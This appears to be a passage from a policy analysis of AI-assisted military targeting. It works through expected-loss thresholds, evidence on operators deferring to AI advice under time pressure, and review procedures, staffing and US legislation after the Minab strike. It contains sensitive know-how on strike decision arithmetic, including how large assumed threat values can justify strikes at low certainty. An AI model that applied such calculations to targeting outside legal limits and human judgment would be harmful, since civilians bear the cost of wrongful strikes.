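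Sequential testing deals with evidence that arrives in pieces. In the version that the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, the tester keeps making observations and multiplying their likelihood ratios until the product crosses an upper or a lower limit. For given error rates, this takes fewer observations on average than a test of fixed length, because clear cases end early.

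In the launcher case, the ground unit's sighting raised the probability from 16 to 65 per cent, and the radar track raised it to 94.8. This is just under the threshold of 95.2 per cent, so the operator would look for one more piece of evidence. Launch equipment visible from the side, with a ratio of 8, would raise the probability to about 99 per cent. The gap between 94.8 and 95.2 isn't meaningful, because the ratios are guesses. The method is useful mainly because it sets the stopping points before the evidence comes in, so that an operator who wants to strike doesn't stop at the first encouraging report or keep asking until somebody agrees.

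Wald's basic test assumes independent observations and has no deadline. With a deadline, the limits for proceeding and abandoning have to move closer together as time runs out. An operator at 97 per cent with three minutes left can reasonably wait for another check, but once no further check is possible, the operator has to decide by the simple threshold alone.

### What the numbers leave out

The p in the formula differs from the number on the screen. In the town, where launchers are rare, a displayed 90 per cent corresponds to a p of only about 0.16. The probability must also cover everything that makes the vehicle a lawful target. If there is a 95 per cent chance that it is a launcher, and a 95 per cent chance that a launcher in that street belongs to the enemy, the chance of both is only about 90 per cent, which is below the threshold even though each probability alone would pass it.

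The formula also leaves out the harm from a correct strike, which may kill people in the warehouse. If that harm is H, the threshold becomes W / (W + M − H). With H at 0.5, it rises from 95 to almost 98 per cent. If H is as large as M, no probability below certainty makes striking the less harmful choice.

M is harder to agree on. A value of 1 may be generous for a launcher that would sit unused for a week. For one about to fire on a crowded barracks or a town, M might be 10, which would lower the threshold to 67 per cent. The people it threatens have as strong a claim to protection as the driver of a pipe lorry. Any approach that counts only wrong strikes leaves them out, which is the best argument against demanding near certainty every time.

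But if there is no limit on M, the formula can justify almost any strike. With M at 60 and W at 20, the threshold is 25 per cent, so an operator could strike a vehicle that was three times as likely to be something else as to be the target. The law prevents this by limiting what the operator may do, regardless of the formula's result. Attackers must make feasible checks even if the calculated value of checking is low. The rule of proportionality, which prohibits attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, applies even if the identification is certain. The calculation can only help the operator choose between options that are already lawful.

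Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, show what can happen when modellers turn proportionality into a score. They simulated an hour of planning for a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city, in which a person and an AI system weighed the military advantage against harm to civilians. The score stayed slightly positive for the first half-hour. Then trust in the AI collapsed, the model withdrew the AI's authority, and the military advantage fell below zero, because the modellers had tied part of the advantage to that authority. A real air-defence system doesn't lose its military value when planners stop trusting their software. The parameters were assumptions, so the result isn't evidence about real planning. The model does include a sensible rule that gives the AI less authority and slows the arrival of new tasks when the person's workload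 passes a safety limit.

### Which deadlines are real?

Time affects the formulas only through q, the chance of losing the target, and M, how bad losing it would be. The operator has no reason to hurry for a deadline that changes neither.

| Why must the decision come now? | What happens if the operator waits | Effect on the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| The launcher is about to fire on friendly forces | People may die during the check | High q and high M |
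| The vehicle is about to drive under cover | It may escape, though staff may find it again | High q, and M depends on the threat |
| The plan lists the target for today | Staff could strike it tomorrow | Low q unless the target can move |
| Other targets are waiting | The queue grows | No change for this target, but a cost elsewhere |
| The team normally decides within two minutes | Nothing | No change |

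The school in Minab belonged in the third row, with q close to zero.

The fourth row is harder to dismiss because, if some of the waiting targets really are launchers, a long check on one vehicle may give another time to fire. Headquarters could add staff, slow the supply of new targets or put the most dangerous targets first.

A fixed time limit leaves the operator short of time only if the task needs longer than the limit allows. In a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the measure that best fitted the judgements of 197 people was the time a task needs minus the time available, divided by the time it needs. If the operator has two minutes and a call about friendly launchers takes ninety seconds, there is no shortfall. If the call takes five minutes, the shortfall is 60 per cent. Headquarters can remove this shortfall by having the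 answer ready.

An urgent deadline can exist only if the identification is correct. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, because the crew believed an Iranian fighter was attacking them. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. They thought they had to fire before the aircraft reached them, but an airliner posed no such threat. Similarly, the vehicle in the launcher case could fire at any moment only if it is a launcher. The formula accounts for this by multiplying M by p. An operator who also raises p because the threat sounds urgent counts the urgency twice, unless it comes from separate evidence, such as a launch tube rising into position.

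### What people do when the clock is running

A hurried operator may not use a pause that a model recommends. Most experiments on time pressure involve medicine, security screening or puzzles. In the West Point experiment, the time limit (7 or 10 seconds) varied together with how much of the aircraft participants could see, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time.

A countdown timer can affect people's decisions even when it doesn't enforce a deadline. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) asked people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by following written rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time. A timer counted down from 60 seconds, turned red and kept running below zero, but participants could take as long as they liked. In an experiment with 316 people, participants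 who saw the AI's recommendation before answering followed poor recommendations significantly more often with the timer than without it.

An earlier experiment with 159 people, who alternated between blocks with and without timers, found no significant increase. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked with timers kept working in much the same way without them. That could explain the weak result, and it suggests that a team used to urgent targets may also rush when the target is not urgent, such as a building that will stay in place.

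Relying more on automation when time is short isn't always a mistake. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants judged whether they showed the same person, then saw a machine's answer and could change their own. They knew that the machine was right 92.3 per cent of the time. They changed their answer in 17.7 per cent of trials after a 2-second view and 14.8 per cent after a 10-second view. The machine was much more accurate than the participants, so its advice helped them most after the shortest view.

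When the machine was wrong, people's accuracy still fell by 31 per cent after the 10-second view and by about 44 per cent after the 2-second view. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the machine made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. People who had been guessing switched to a wrong answer a third of the time, compared with 7 per cent of the time for people who had felt certain.

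Specialists can also be swayed by wrong automated advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. In about 7 per cent of the assisted assessments, an expert abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. These errors were no more frequent under the time limit, but they were larger, and experts gave the AI's estimate more weight. More experienced experts relied on it less.

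*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) found that a time limit had almost no effect on how often people followed faulty AI advice. In the experiment, 485 people were given reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Those who consulted it followed its faulty advice 74.6 per cent of the time without a limit and 72.3 per cent with a limit of 30 seconds. Deference may already have been too common to rise much. Overall accuracy fell from 51.9 per cent without the limit to 38.9 per cent with it, perhaps partly because unanswered problems counted as wrong. In another experiment, payment for correct answers combined with immediate feedback roughly doubled the rate at which people rejected faulty advice, from 20 to 42 per cent. Operators in war seldom get feedback that quickly, if at all.

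The evidence suggests that time pressure often makes people rely more on a machine, and that whether this leads to more errors depends on how good the machine is and how much people can see for themselves. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on external tools "robust", but that seems too strong for advice from automation. Rosbach and colleagues describe earlier findings as mixed, with some studies reporting less reliance when time was short.

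Time pressure also makes people miss things. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy fell from 90.4 per cent under low to 83.7 per cent under high time pressure. Missed targets rose by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by 4. An operator under time pressure might similarly miss a person beside the vehicle whom the software hasn't marked.

None of these experiments let people pause. The closest evidence comes from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). The researchers asked people about obscure visual details in films, always let them decline to answer, and chose an AI model that was nearly always wrong about such details. In one experiment, people declined 36 per cent of the questions without AI and 6 per cent when they could consult it. In a repeat with wrong answers prepared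 in advance, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent.

In another experiment, with 853 people, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in targeting software. Some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". By the threshold formula, they should have answered only when they were more than 50 per cent sure. They said "I don't know" to 39 per cent of the questions without AI advice but to 7 per cent with it, although only about 14 per cent of the answers they gave with the advice were correct.

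The participants didn't know how bad the advice was, and no lives depended on their answers to questions about films. They also had no deadline, and declining gave them no new information, whereas a good pause would. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about relying on operators to decide when to pause. A label on the screen may keep them from feeling the uncertainty that would have led them to ask for a check.

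### If time runs out

Somebody should decide in advance what happens if the operator asks whether any friendly unit has a launcher near the warehouse and gets no reply within the two minutes. One possible default is not to strike unless an authorised person decides, on the evidence already available, to go ahead.

The arithmetic supports this default in most uncertain cases. When a wrong strike is worse than a missed target, the probability that the vehicle is the target must be above 50 per cent to justify an attack. Reaching the end of the two minutes doesn't raise that probability, and an unanswered question isn't a "no". As in any arrangement that requires approval, distraction or a broken radio can't by itself cause a strike. If operators rarely say "I don't know" when they can see a machine's answer, the default withholds the strike as if they had said it.

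There are serious objections to refusing automatically when the radio is silent. If an operator honestly puts the probability that the identification is correct at 97 per cent, the expected loss is 0.6 for striking and 0.97 for abandoning. The silence hasn't weakened the existing evidence, so refusing would waste it. An enemy who learns of the rule could also try to keep every vehicle ambiguous for two minutes, perhaps by parking beside civilian buildings.

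A default of not attacking may also be too comfortable for the people who apply it. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. A commander who lets a launcher go may never have to answer for the people it later kills. Armed forces that measure success by targets struck encourage the opposite bias, but the two may not cancel out.

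These objections are strongest against a default that forbids any decision at the deadline, and much weaker against one that requires somebody to decide. If rockets are about to hit a barracks and the evidence is strong, a commander can decide to proceed without the last reply, provided that waiting for it is no longer feasible and the attack is otherwise lawful. The commander should be able to name evidence that justifies the strike regardless of the deadline.

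The operator should also consider other ways to protect the people in danger that could work without a strike. If a warning gets most of the people in the barracks into shelter and reduces M from 10 to 5, the threshold rises from 67 to 80 per cent. Following the vehicle with another drone lowers q.

In the launcher case, where the probability is currently 16 per cent and there is no sign that the vehicle is about to fire, the default should be not to strike. Striking by default would be defensible only if the evidence had already passed the threshold, and then a commander could simply approve the attack.

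### What should reopen an approval

A commander's approval depends on the facts known when it was given. The law requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended only once the mistake is apparent, so a working rule should apply earlier, when new information could have changed the commander's decision.

The probability that the target is correctly identified is often only slightly above the threshold for attack. At 97 per cent, the odds that the vehicle is a launcher are about 32 to 1, and at the threshold of 95 per cent they are 19 to 1. A single observation that is more than 1.7 times as likely with a lorry as with a launcher would bring the probability below the threshold. Seeing men unload pipes would certainly be enough, though seeing a man calmly check the tyres might not be.

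Discovering that earlier evidence is unreliable matters as much as a new sighting. If the 97 per cent probability relied partly on a report with a likelihood ratio of 10, and staff discover that its sender was only repeating the software's label, the probability falls to about 76 per cent. An operator who watches only for changes in the video would miss this.

Some events should reopen the approval without any calculation:

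- The sensors lose the vehicle, or its position no longer matches the approved one.
- Someone reports a friendly unit, a protected site or civilians whom the approval didn't take into account.
- A source withdraws or corrects a report, or staff find that an image is older than they thought.
- The operator has to change the weapon, the aim point or the direction of attack in a way that could affect people nearby.
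- The reason for the hurry disappears, for example because the driver switches off the engine and walks away.

A fall in the chance of escape is easy to overlook because it doesn't make the vehicle any less likely to be a launcher. Suppose the commander approved a strike two minutes ago, when the vehicle was 97 per cent likely to be a launcher, because it had an 80 per cent chance of escaping. If that chance is now 10 per cent, the expected loss from pausing has fallen from about 0.82 to 0.29. The expected loss from striking is still 0.6, so it is now worth pausing to check.

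Reopening an approval means holding the attack while someone with authority reviews the new fact, and the attack may still go ahead. If every new remark restarted the approval process, staff could never finish, and they might learn to keep doubts to themselves. A second drone sighting of the same vehicle in the same place, for example, needs no new approval. If unsure whether a fact matters, the operator can consider whether the commander would have wanted to know it before approving the strike.

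Staff can also return to a target they abandoned. If the missing radar track turns up ten minutes later, they should reconsider the launcher, but they need to confirm again that it is the same vehicle and that nobody has since walked into the street beside it.

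## How can displays and procedures make a pause possible?

Operators are unlikely to pause over a label that looks certain, and a pause achieves little if nobody is free to answer their questions. Developers can address the first problem by changing what the screen shows, and commanders can address the second through staffing and rules. Researchers have tested hardly any of these measures on target identification, so the evidence for them comes mostly from related experiments and from what went wrong in actual strikes.

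### Answering before the label appears

When the software finds the vehicle by the warehouse, it could draw a plain box around it and hold back the label and the percentage. An analyst would record "launcher", "something else" or "can't tell" before the label appeared. A disagreement between the analyst's answer and the label would be a reason to pause.

An analyst's agreement with the software is stronger evidence if the analyst identified the target before seeing the software's label. Unless that first answer is recorded, nobody can tell afterwards whether the analyst agreed with the software or deferred to it.

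The experiments only partly support this measure. Holbrook's participants, working from memory, mostly deferred to the robot even after answering first. A stricter version would let the analyst change a recorded answer only by naming something visible in the image.

The delay is perhaps ten seconds, which matters in the launcher case but not for a building on next week's list. The box also reveals that the software has marked a suspected target, because everyone in the room knows what the boxes mean.

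### What to put beside the percentage

For the launcher, the display could add one line: "Lorry 7 per cent. Live video. Tested on clear images, half of them launchers." If the developers never tested the software in similar conditions, the display could replace the percentage with "not tested here", since people may keep using a number despite a warning beside it. For a building, the display needs to show the dates of both the image and the last review.

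The experiments on combat-identification aids support showing how reliable the software is, but they didn't test showing the age of its data, which is the addition Minab most clearly suggests.

Some systems also show which parts of the image led to the label. *RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) describes software that inspects steel surfaces for defects and gives the inspector a heat map of the areas that most influenced the label. The paper cautions that the map doesn't prove the label correct.

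If 900 of 1,000 targets carried an "old image" warning, staff would soon learn to click past it. People can also ignore a warning they have understood. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), a July review of bills in Congress, cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. If that is right, a clearer display would not have been enough, and the system would have had to keep the target from going forward until someone resolved the warning.

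Most of the work is in storing and linking the records that the display uses. The display can show the date of an image only if somebody stored that date, and it can't show an analyst's doubts if they are in a database with no link to the targeting software.

### A written reason

A procedure could require the approver to state, before approving an attack, what evidence other than the software's label shows that the object is a lawful target. "A ground unit saw it fire this morning and we have tracked it since" would be an adequate answer about the vehicle's identity, but "high confidence" would not. With two minutes left, the approver could give this answer aloud on a recorded channel.

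An approver who can't complete the sentence giving a reason for approval has grounds to pause. Investigators would also know later which claim to check. But people under pressure develop stock phrases, so somebody would have to read a sample of the reasons and send back any that lack substance. The benefit is plausible, though none of the experiments on machine identifications tested it.

A bill in the US House of Representatives would go further by making commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The requirement would apply for the first five years after the bill became law, with an exemption for missile defence. It would stop one AI program from being used to confirm another's mistake, but a non-AI source isn't necessarily independent. People typed the entry that described the Minab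 school as a naval facility, so a commander could perhaps have met the requirement by consulting that incorrect record. Meanwhile, a radar track processed by software might not qualify, even though its errors would be unrelated to those of the drone's camera. A better rule would require a source that doesn't share data with the first identification, whether or not it uses AI.

### A separate approver and a second reviewer

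People who have spent an hour looking for a launcher may want a vehicle they find to be one. An approver who took no part in the search has less reason to want this, which is the main argument for separating searching from approving. Separating them helps little if the approver sees only the finished recommendation. Just Security doubts that a person exercises meaningful control by approving an output without examining the data and assumptions behind it. The approver therefore needs the image, its sources and the searcher's strongest reason against the attack, which otherwise tends to be left out of the handover. This takes time and a second person, whom a small drone crew may not be able to spare.

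A second reviewer can catch errors the first one misses, but should answer before seeing the first reviewer's answer and, where possible, use another source. Suppose 100 false identifications reach the first reviewer, who accepts 20. A second reviewer who is equally good and makes independent errors would accept 4 of those 20. One who has seen the first reviewer's approval might accept 15, which leaves almost four times as many errors with the same staff.

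If there are too few people to review everything twice, commanders have to choose which cases get a second review. A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would require additional human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs. This is sensible, but it would miss wrong identifications that the software reports with high confidence, and the cloud experiments produced many of those. A second review of targets near civilians, plus a random sample of the rest, would catch some of them.

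### Who can stop the attack

A commander could give every crew member the authority to hold an attack with one agreed word. The person who uses it then says what question needs an answer, and only someone with authority to approve the attack can resume it. With this rule, anyone aboard the Kunduz gunship who worried that the coordinates now led to a different building could have held fire without first persuading the others.

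Junior staff won't use their authority to call a stop if they expect to be blamed whenever the target turns out to be real. Crews could practise stops in exercises, and commanders could choose not to punish reasonable ones. Some launchers will escape as a result, because a stop near the deadline may mean abandoning the attack.

Human intervention isn't always safer. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that US Navy pilots must keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches their F/A-18, because manual correction makes a crash more likely. She argues that a human in the loop can give a false sense of security, and that testing, training and doctrine do more to reduce the risk. The comparison is a good warning against assuming that adding a human solves the problem, but it is a weaker argument against stopping an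 attack. The aircraft's computer does a narrow task that engineers can test in advance, whereas the targeting software may be working in a town where nobody has tested it. Holding fire also doesn't carry the crash risk of manual correction during a launch.

### The two-threshold rule

Many civilian organisations save reviewers' time by letting software decide the easy cases. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, work out how to do this with two thresholds. The software rejects everything that scores below the lower threshold, accepts everything at or above the upper one, and refers the rest to reviewers. With thresholds of 20 and 95 per cent, for example, it accepts an item at 97 per cent but refers an item at 60 per cent to a reviewer.

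They assume that the scores are perfectly calibrated and that reviewers never make mistakes. All false acceptances therefore come from the automatic zone, where 100 items accepted with a score of 98 per cent contain two errors on average. The designer chooses the pair of thresholds that gives the best results for the number of reviews the organisation can carry out.

In one of Muric and Minton's simulations, referring 20 per cent of items for review gave an F1 score of about 0.93. F1 is a measure between 0 and 1 that combines the share of real matches found with the share of reported matches that are correct. Referring more items raised the score further, but by smaller and smaller amounts. On a real system for matching records, they calculated an F1 above 0.985 with under 3 per cent of items referred. They had no correct answers to check this against, so they had to assume that the system's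 scores were calibrated.

The rule suits matching records, where people can usually undo mistakes. For attacks, automatic acceptance would mean striking some wrong targets that nobody had looked at, even if both assumptions held. They wouldn't hold in the town where 1 vehicle in 50 is a launcher. A score of 98 per cent, based on a test in which half the vehicles were launchers, corresponds to a probability of only 50 per cent there.

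The rule would also send reviewers to the wrong cases. If all errors are equally bad, a review is most useful at a probability of 50 per cent, where the software is most likely to be wrong. But if a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a missed launcher, as in the earlier model, a perfect check prevents the expected harm of striking or of abandoning the strike, whichever is smaller.

| Real probability that the vehicle is a launcher | Expected loss that a perfect check prevents |
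|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.95 |
| 98% | 0.40 |
| 99.5% | 0.10 |

The most valuable cases to review are those at about 95 per cent, where a designer might well start automatic acceptance. Muric and Minton mention that their method can be adapted to treat some errors as worse than others, but leave this to later work.

Automatic rejection is less dangerous because it can't cause a strike by itself. But it can keep everyone from seeing a real launcher, so staff should check a sample of the rejected objects. A force with enough reviewers could keep the lower threshold and have people review everything above it.

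### How many cases can one reviewer take?

A confidence threshold can create far more review work than its designers expect. In the steel study, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya's software classified 268 of 270 test images correctly. It referred an image to a person if its confidence in the top label was below 0.90, or if the top two labels were less than 0.10 apart. The second condition never referred any additional images, because a top label at 0.90 or above leaves at most 0.10 for all the others.

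At a threshold of 0.90, only 33 images passed, and the other 237 went to human review. Both of the software's errors were among the 237, but an inspector would have had to examine nearly 120 images for each error. The software was right on over 99 per cent of the images it referred, so its confidence figures were much too low. The workload that a threshold creates depends on how the program scales its scores. Inspectors who find an error only once in 120 images may also stop expecting one.

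Commanders can limit the number of identifications each reviewer checks per day. Suppose a headquarters receives 500 identifications a day and a proper check takes three minutes. That is 25 hours of work, which requires five people if each can review carefully for at most six hours. With two people, each check gets less than a minute and a half. Commanders should base the limit on the measured time for a proper check. When the reviewers reach it, the remaining targets have to wait.

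Reviewers also need some spare time, or nobody will be free when an urgent case arrives. In the simplest standard model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average time from arrival to decision is the average checking time divided by the share of time the reviewer is free. If checks average 3 minutes, a decision takes an average of 6 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 15 minutes at 80 per cent and an hour at 95 per cent. The launcher will be gone in all of these cases unless urgent targets go to the front of the queue or have their own reviewer. Keeping reviewers partly free requires extra staff, who will sometimes appear to have nothing to do, and may slow the campaign.

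### Testing whether review works

An armed force may point to a low override rate, the share of identifications that reviewers reject, as a sign that the software is accurate and its staff are satisfied with it. The rate alone proves nothing. Two headquarters that each review 1,000 identifications could report the same figure:

| | Headquarters A | Headquarters B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong identifications from the software | 10 | 200 |
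| Wrong identifications that reviewers reject | 10 | 10 |
| Correct identifications that reviewers reject | 0 | 0 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong identifications approved | 0 | 190 |

A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because the reviewers could be catching errors or rejecting good identifications.

An exercise with planted errors can separate these cases. With no weapons connected, staff review recorded examples, some with false labels, for which the organisers know the correct answers. Some examples should contain an outdated building record instead of a wrong image label, because a test that uses only mislabelled lorries wouldn't have prepared anyone for Minab.

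Such tests need many cases. If reviewers catch all of 30 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be almost 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Reducing that upper limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 errors without a miss. If only 2 per cent of labels are false, as might be true in real work, 300 errors require 15,000 cases. Organisers can plant errors more often, but reviewers will then become more suspicious than on an ordinary shift.

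Time per case is useful mainly for identifying reviews that were too short. Someone who approves a target before the images could have loaded has not reviewed it. A longer time proves less, since a reviewer can leave a file open and look at something else. Comparing the time spent on correct and false labels is more informative. Reviewers who never slow down for false labels probably aren't noticing anything odd about them.

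For each pause, staff should record the question, the answer, whether the decision changed and, if it is ever established, what the object was. Without this record, successful pauses leave no trace. Among targets that can safely wait, a force could also choose some at random for an extra check, after all of them had received the verification the law requires. If the extra check removes 3 targets in 100, the normal process was missing at least that many doubtful ones.

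A log should also show whether AI contributed to the identification, at which stage, what it displayed and what the reviewer had answered beforehand. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that in March more than 120 House Democrats asked Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth whether Maven had identified the Minab school as a target and whether a human had verified it. A good log would make such questions easy to answer. It would also make it possible to compare strikes with and without the software, which Shabibi couldn't do in Somalia.

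Several Senate bills call for tests or records of this kind. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require tests with a realistic civilian presence and an assessment of how people and machines work together. Senator Elissa Slotkin's would allow waivers for certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate is no higher than that of trained human operators. The result of that comparison depends on which errors are counted. A weapon that misses fewer launchers than people do could have a lower total error rate even if it struck more lorries.

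### The case for speed

Most of these measures take time, and the enemy can use that time too. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds, so that leaders can make better decisions "faster than the enemy can react". Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the US Air Force, supports congressional oversight but warns in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) that unnecessary constraints could lead to missed opportunities. He expects the hard part to be loosening the restrictions in time as the technology improves.

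In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the retired Air Force general David Deptula doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be much use in a war with China, because of the pace and scale. He is probably right that nobody could watch every target for days in such a war, but planners could check many fixed sites before it began. They would have the most time to study the sites on the first day's target list.

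The best argument for automation is that it can also check for mistakes. Software can compare every target with a list of hospitals, or old satellite images with new ones, and fatigue doesn't affect it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 planned targets are wrong, and a program flags 8 of those 10 and 50 of the 990 correct ones. At half an hour each, people could investigate the 58 flagged targets in 29 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole list.

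Staff would miss the other two wrong targets if they treated the absence of a flag as clearance, which is roughly what some Centcom staff are said to have done with Maven. Software that flags possible errors should be able to delay an attack but never to approve one. A false alarm then delays the attack by half an hour. If the software misses an error, the target is no more likely to be attacked than it would have been without the software, provided that people keep making the other checks.

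### The critics and the number of targets

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House, held a hearing on these questions in Washington on 16 September 2026, titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that the witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. None was a serving commander, so the hearing was a better guide to the objections than to how targeting staff work.

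Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, makes a similar criticism. He told Lyngaas that the question is how fast to run with scissors, and that the present approach is to sprint.

Even a review that works well on each target may not protect civilians if the number of targets rises enough. Just Security cites a report that the more than 1,000 targets selected on the first day in Iran were ten times as many as staff could process before Maven. Suppose a headquarters strikes 100 targets a day, and 4 per cent of them are wrong. With better software and good reviewers, it then strikes 1,000 a day, and 2 per cent are wrong. The error rate halves, but the number of wrong strikes rises from 4 a day to 20.

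Defenders of the change can reply that it also destroys 980 real targets a day instead of 96, which may save soldiers and civilians and shorten the war. That argument is serious if the extra targets matter as much as the first hundred, but they probably don't, because commanders tend to strike the most important targets first. Missing a less important target does less harm, so under the cost model the operator should be more certain before striking it. A longer list therefore calls for stricter verification of the targets near the bottom, but the pressure to get through the list pushes staff to verify less strictly.

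Rules about individual targets cannot deal with this problem. Somebody has to ask how many targets the campaign needs and whether there are enough people to check them.

### Which measures has anyone adopted?

Some useful procedures are already in military manuals, such as Norway's rule on re-identifying a person after losing sight of them. After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine old intelligence. In US law, most of the measures described here were still proposals in the autumn of 2026.

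| Measure | Closest proposal in Congress | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | House bill: a non-AI source for AI-generated targets, for five years | Whether the source shares the first one's errors |
| Second review | Gillibrand: extra review of uncertain or anomalous outputs | Errors with high confidence |
| Authority to stop | Senate defence bill: training in how to question, override or disengage AI | How much time people have to do so |
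| Records | Senator Mark Kelly: retention of records about targeting decisions | What investigators need in order to reconstruct a decision |
| Limits on cases per reviewer | None that Just Security found | The pace of strikes as a whole |

The annual defence bill is the most likely way for any of this to become law. The Senate version would require that commanders and operators can supervise, intervene in or stop a system's use of force, and would create a repository of incidents. The House version would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that supports or recommends decisions about force, including tools for developing targets. That would settle whether the directive covers software that only labels vehicles. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it would be a "big change".

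According to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, the House barely passed its version in July. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version that month in protest at the Iran war, and it had not advanced when Congress adjourned at the end of September. According to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Democrats won both chambers in November and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

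It isn't clear whether the directive has changed since. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about an update by President Trump that Gallego said would increase the risk to civilians. But Air & Space Forces Magazine dates the last update to 2023, and Sari treated the 2023 version as current in August.

The clearest change since 2025 is that fewer people are available to check targets. Congress had required the Pentagon to set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and the wider programme was meant to place specialists in civilian harm within targeting teams. Current and former staff told ProPublica that the programme had lost about 90 per cent of its capacity by the time of the Minab strike, according to Salon's *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* (2026). The Pentagon's inspector general described the civilian-protection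 efforts as largely "inactive". Ten Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth in July that the cuts might break federal law.

The policies remain formally in force. A defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the administration wanted to close the centre but needed Congress to change the law first. The administration left the work to a handful of staff, which did not require a change in the law.
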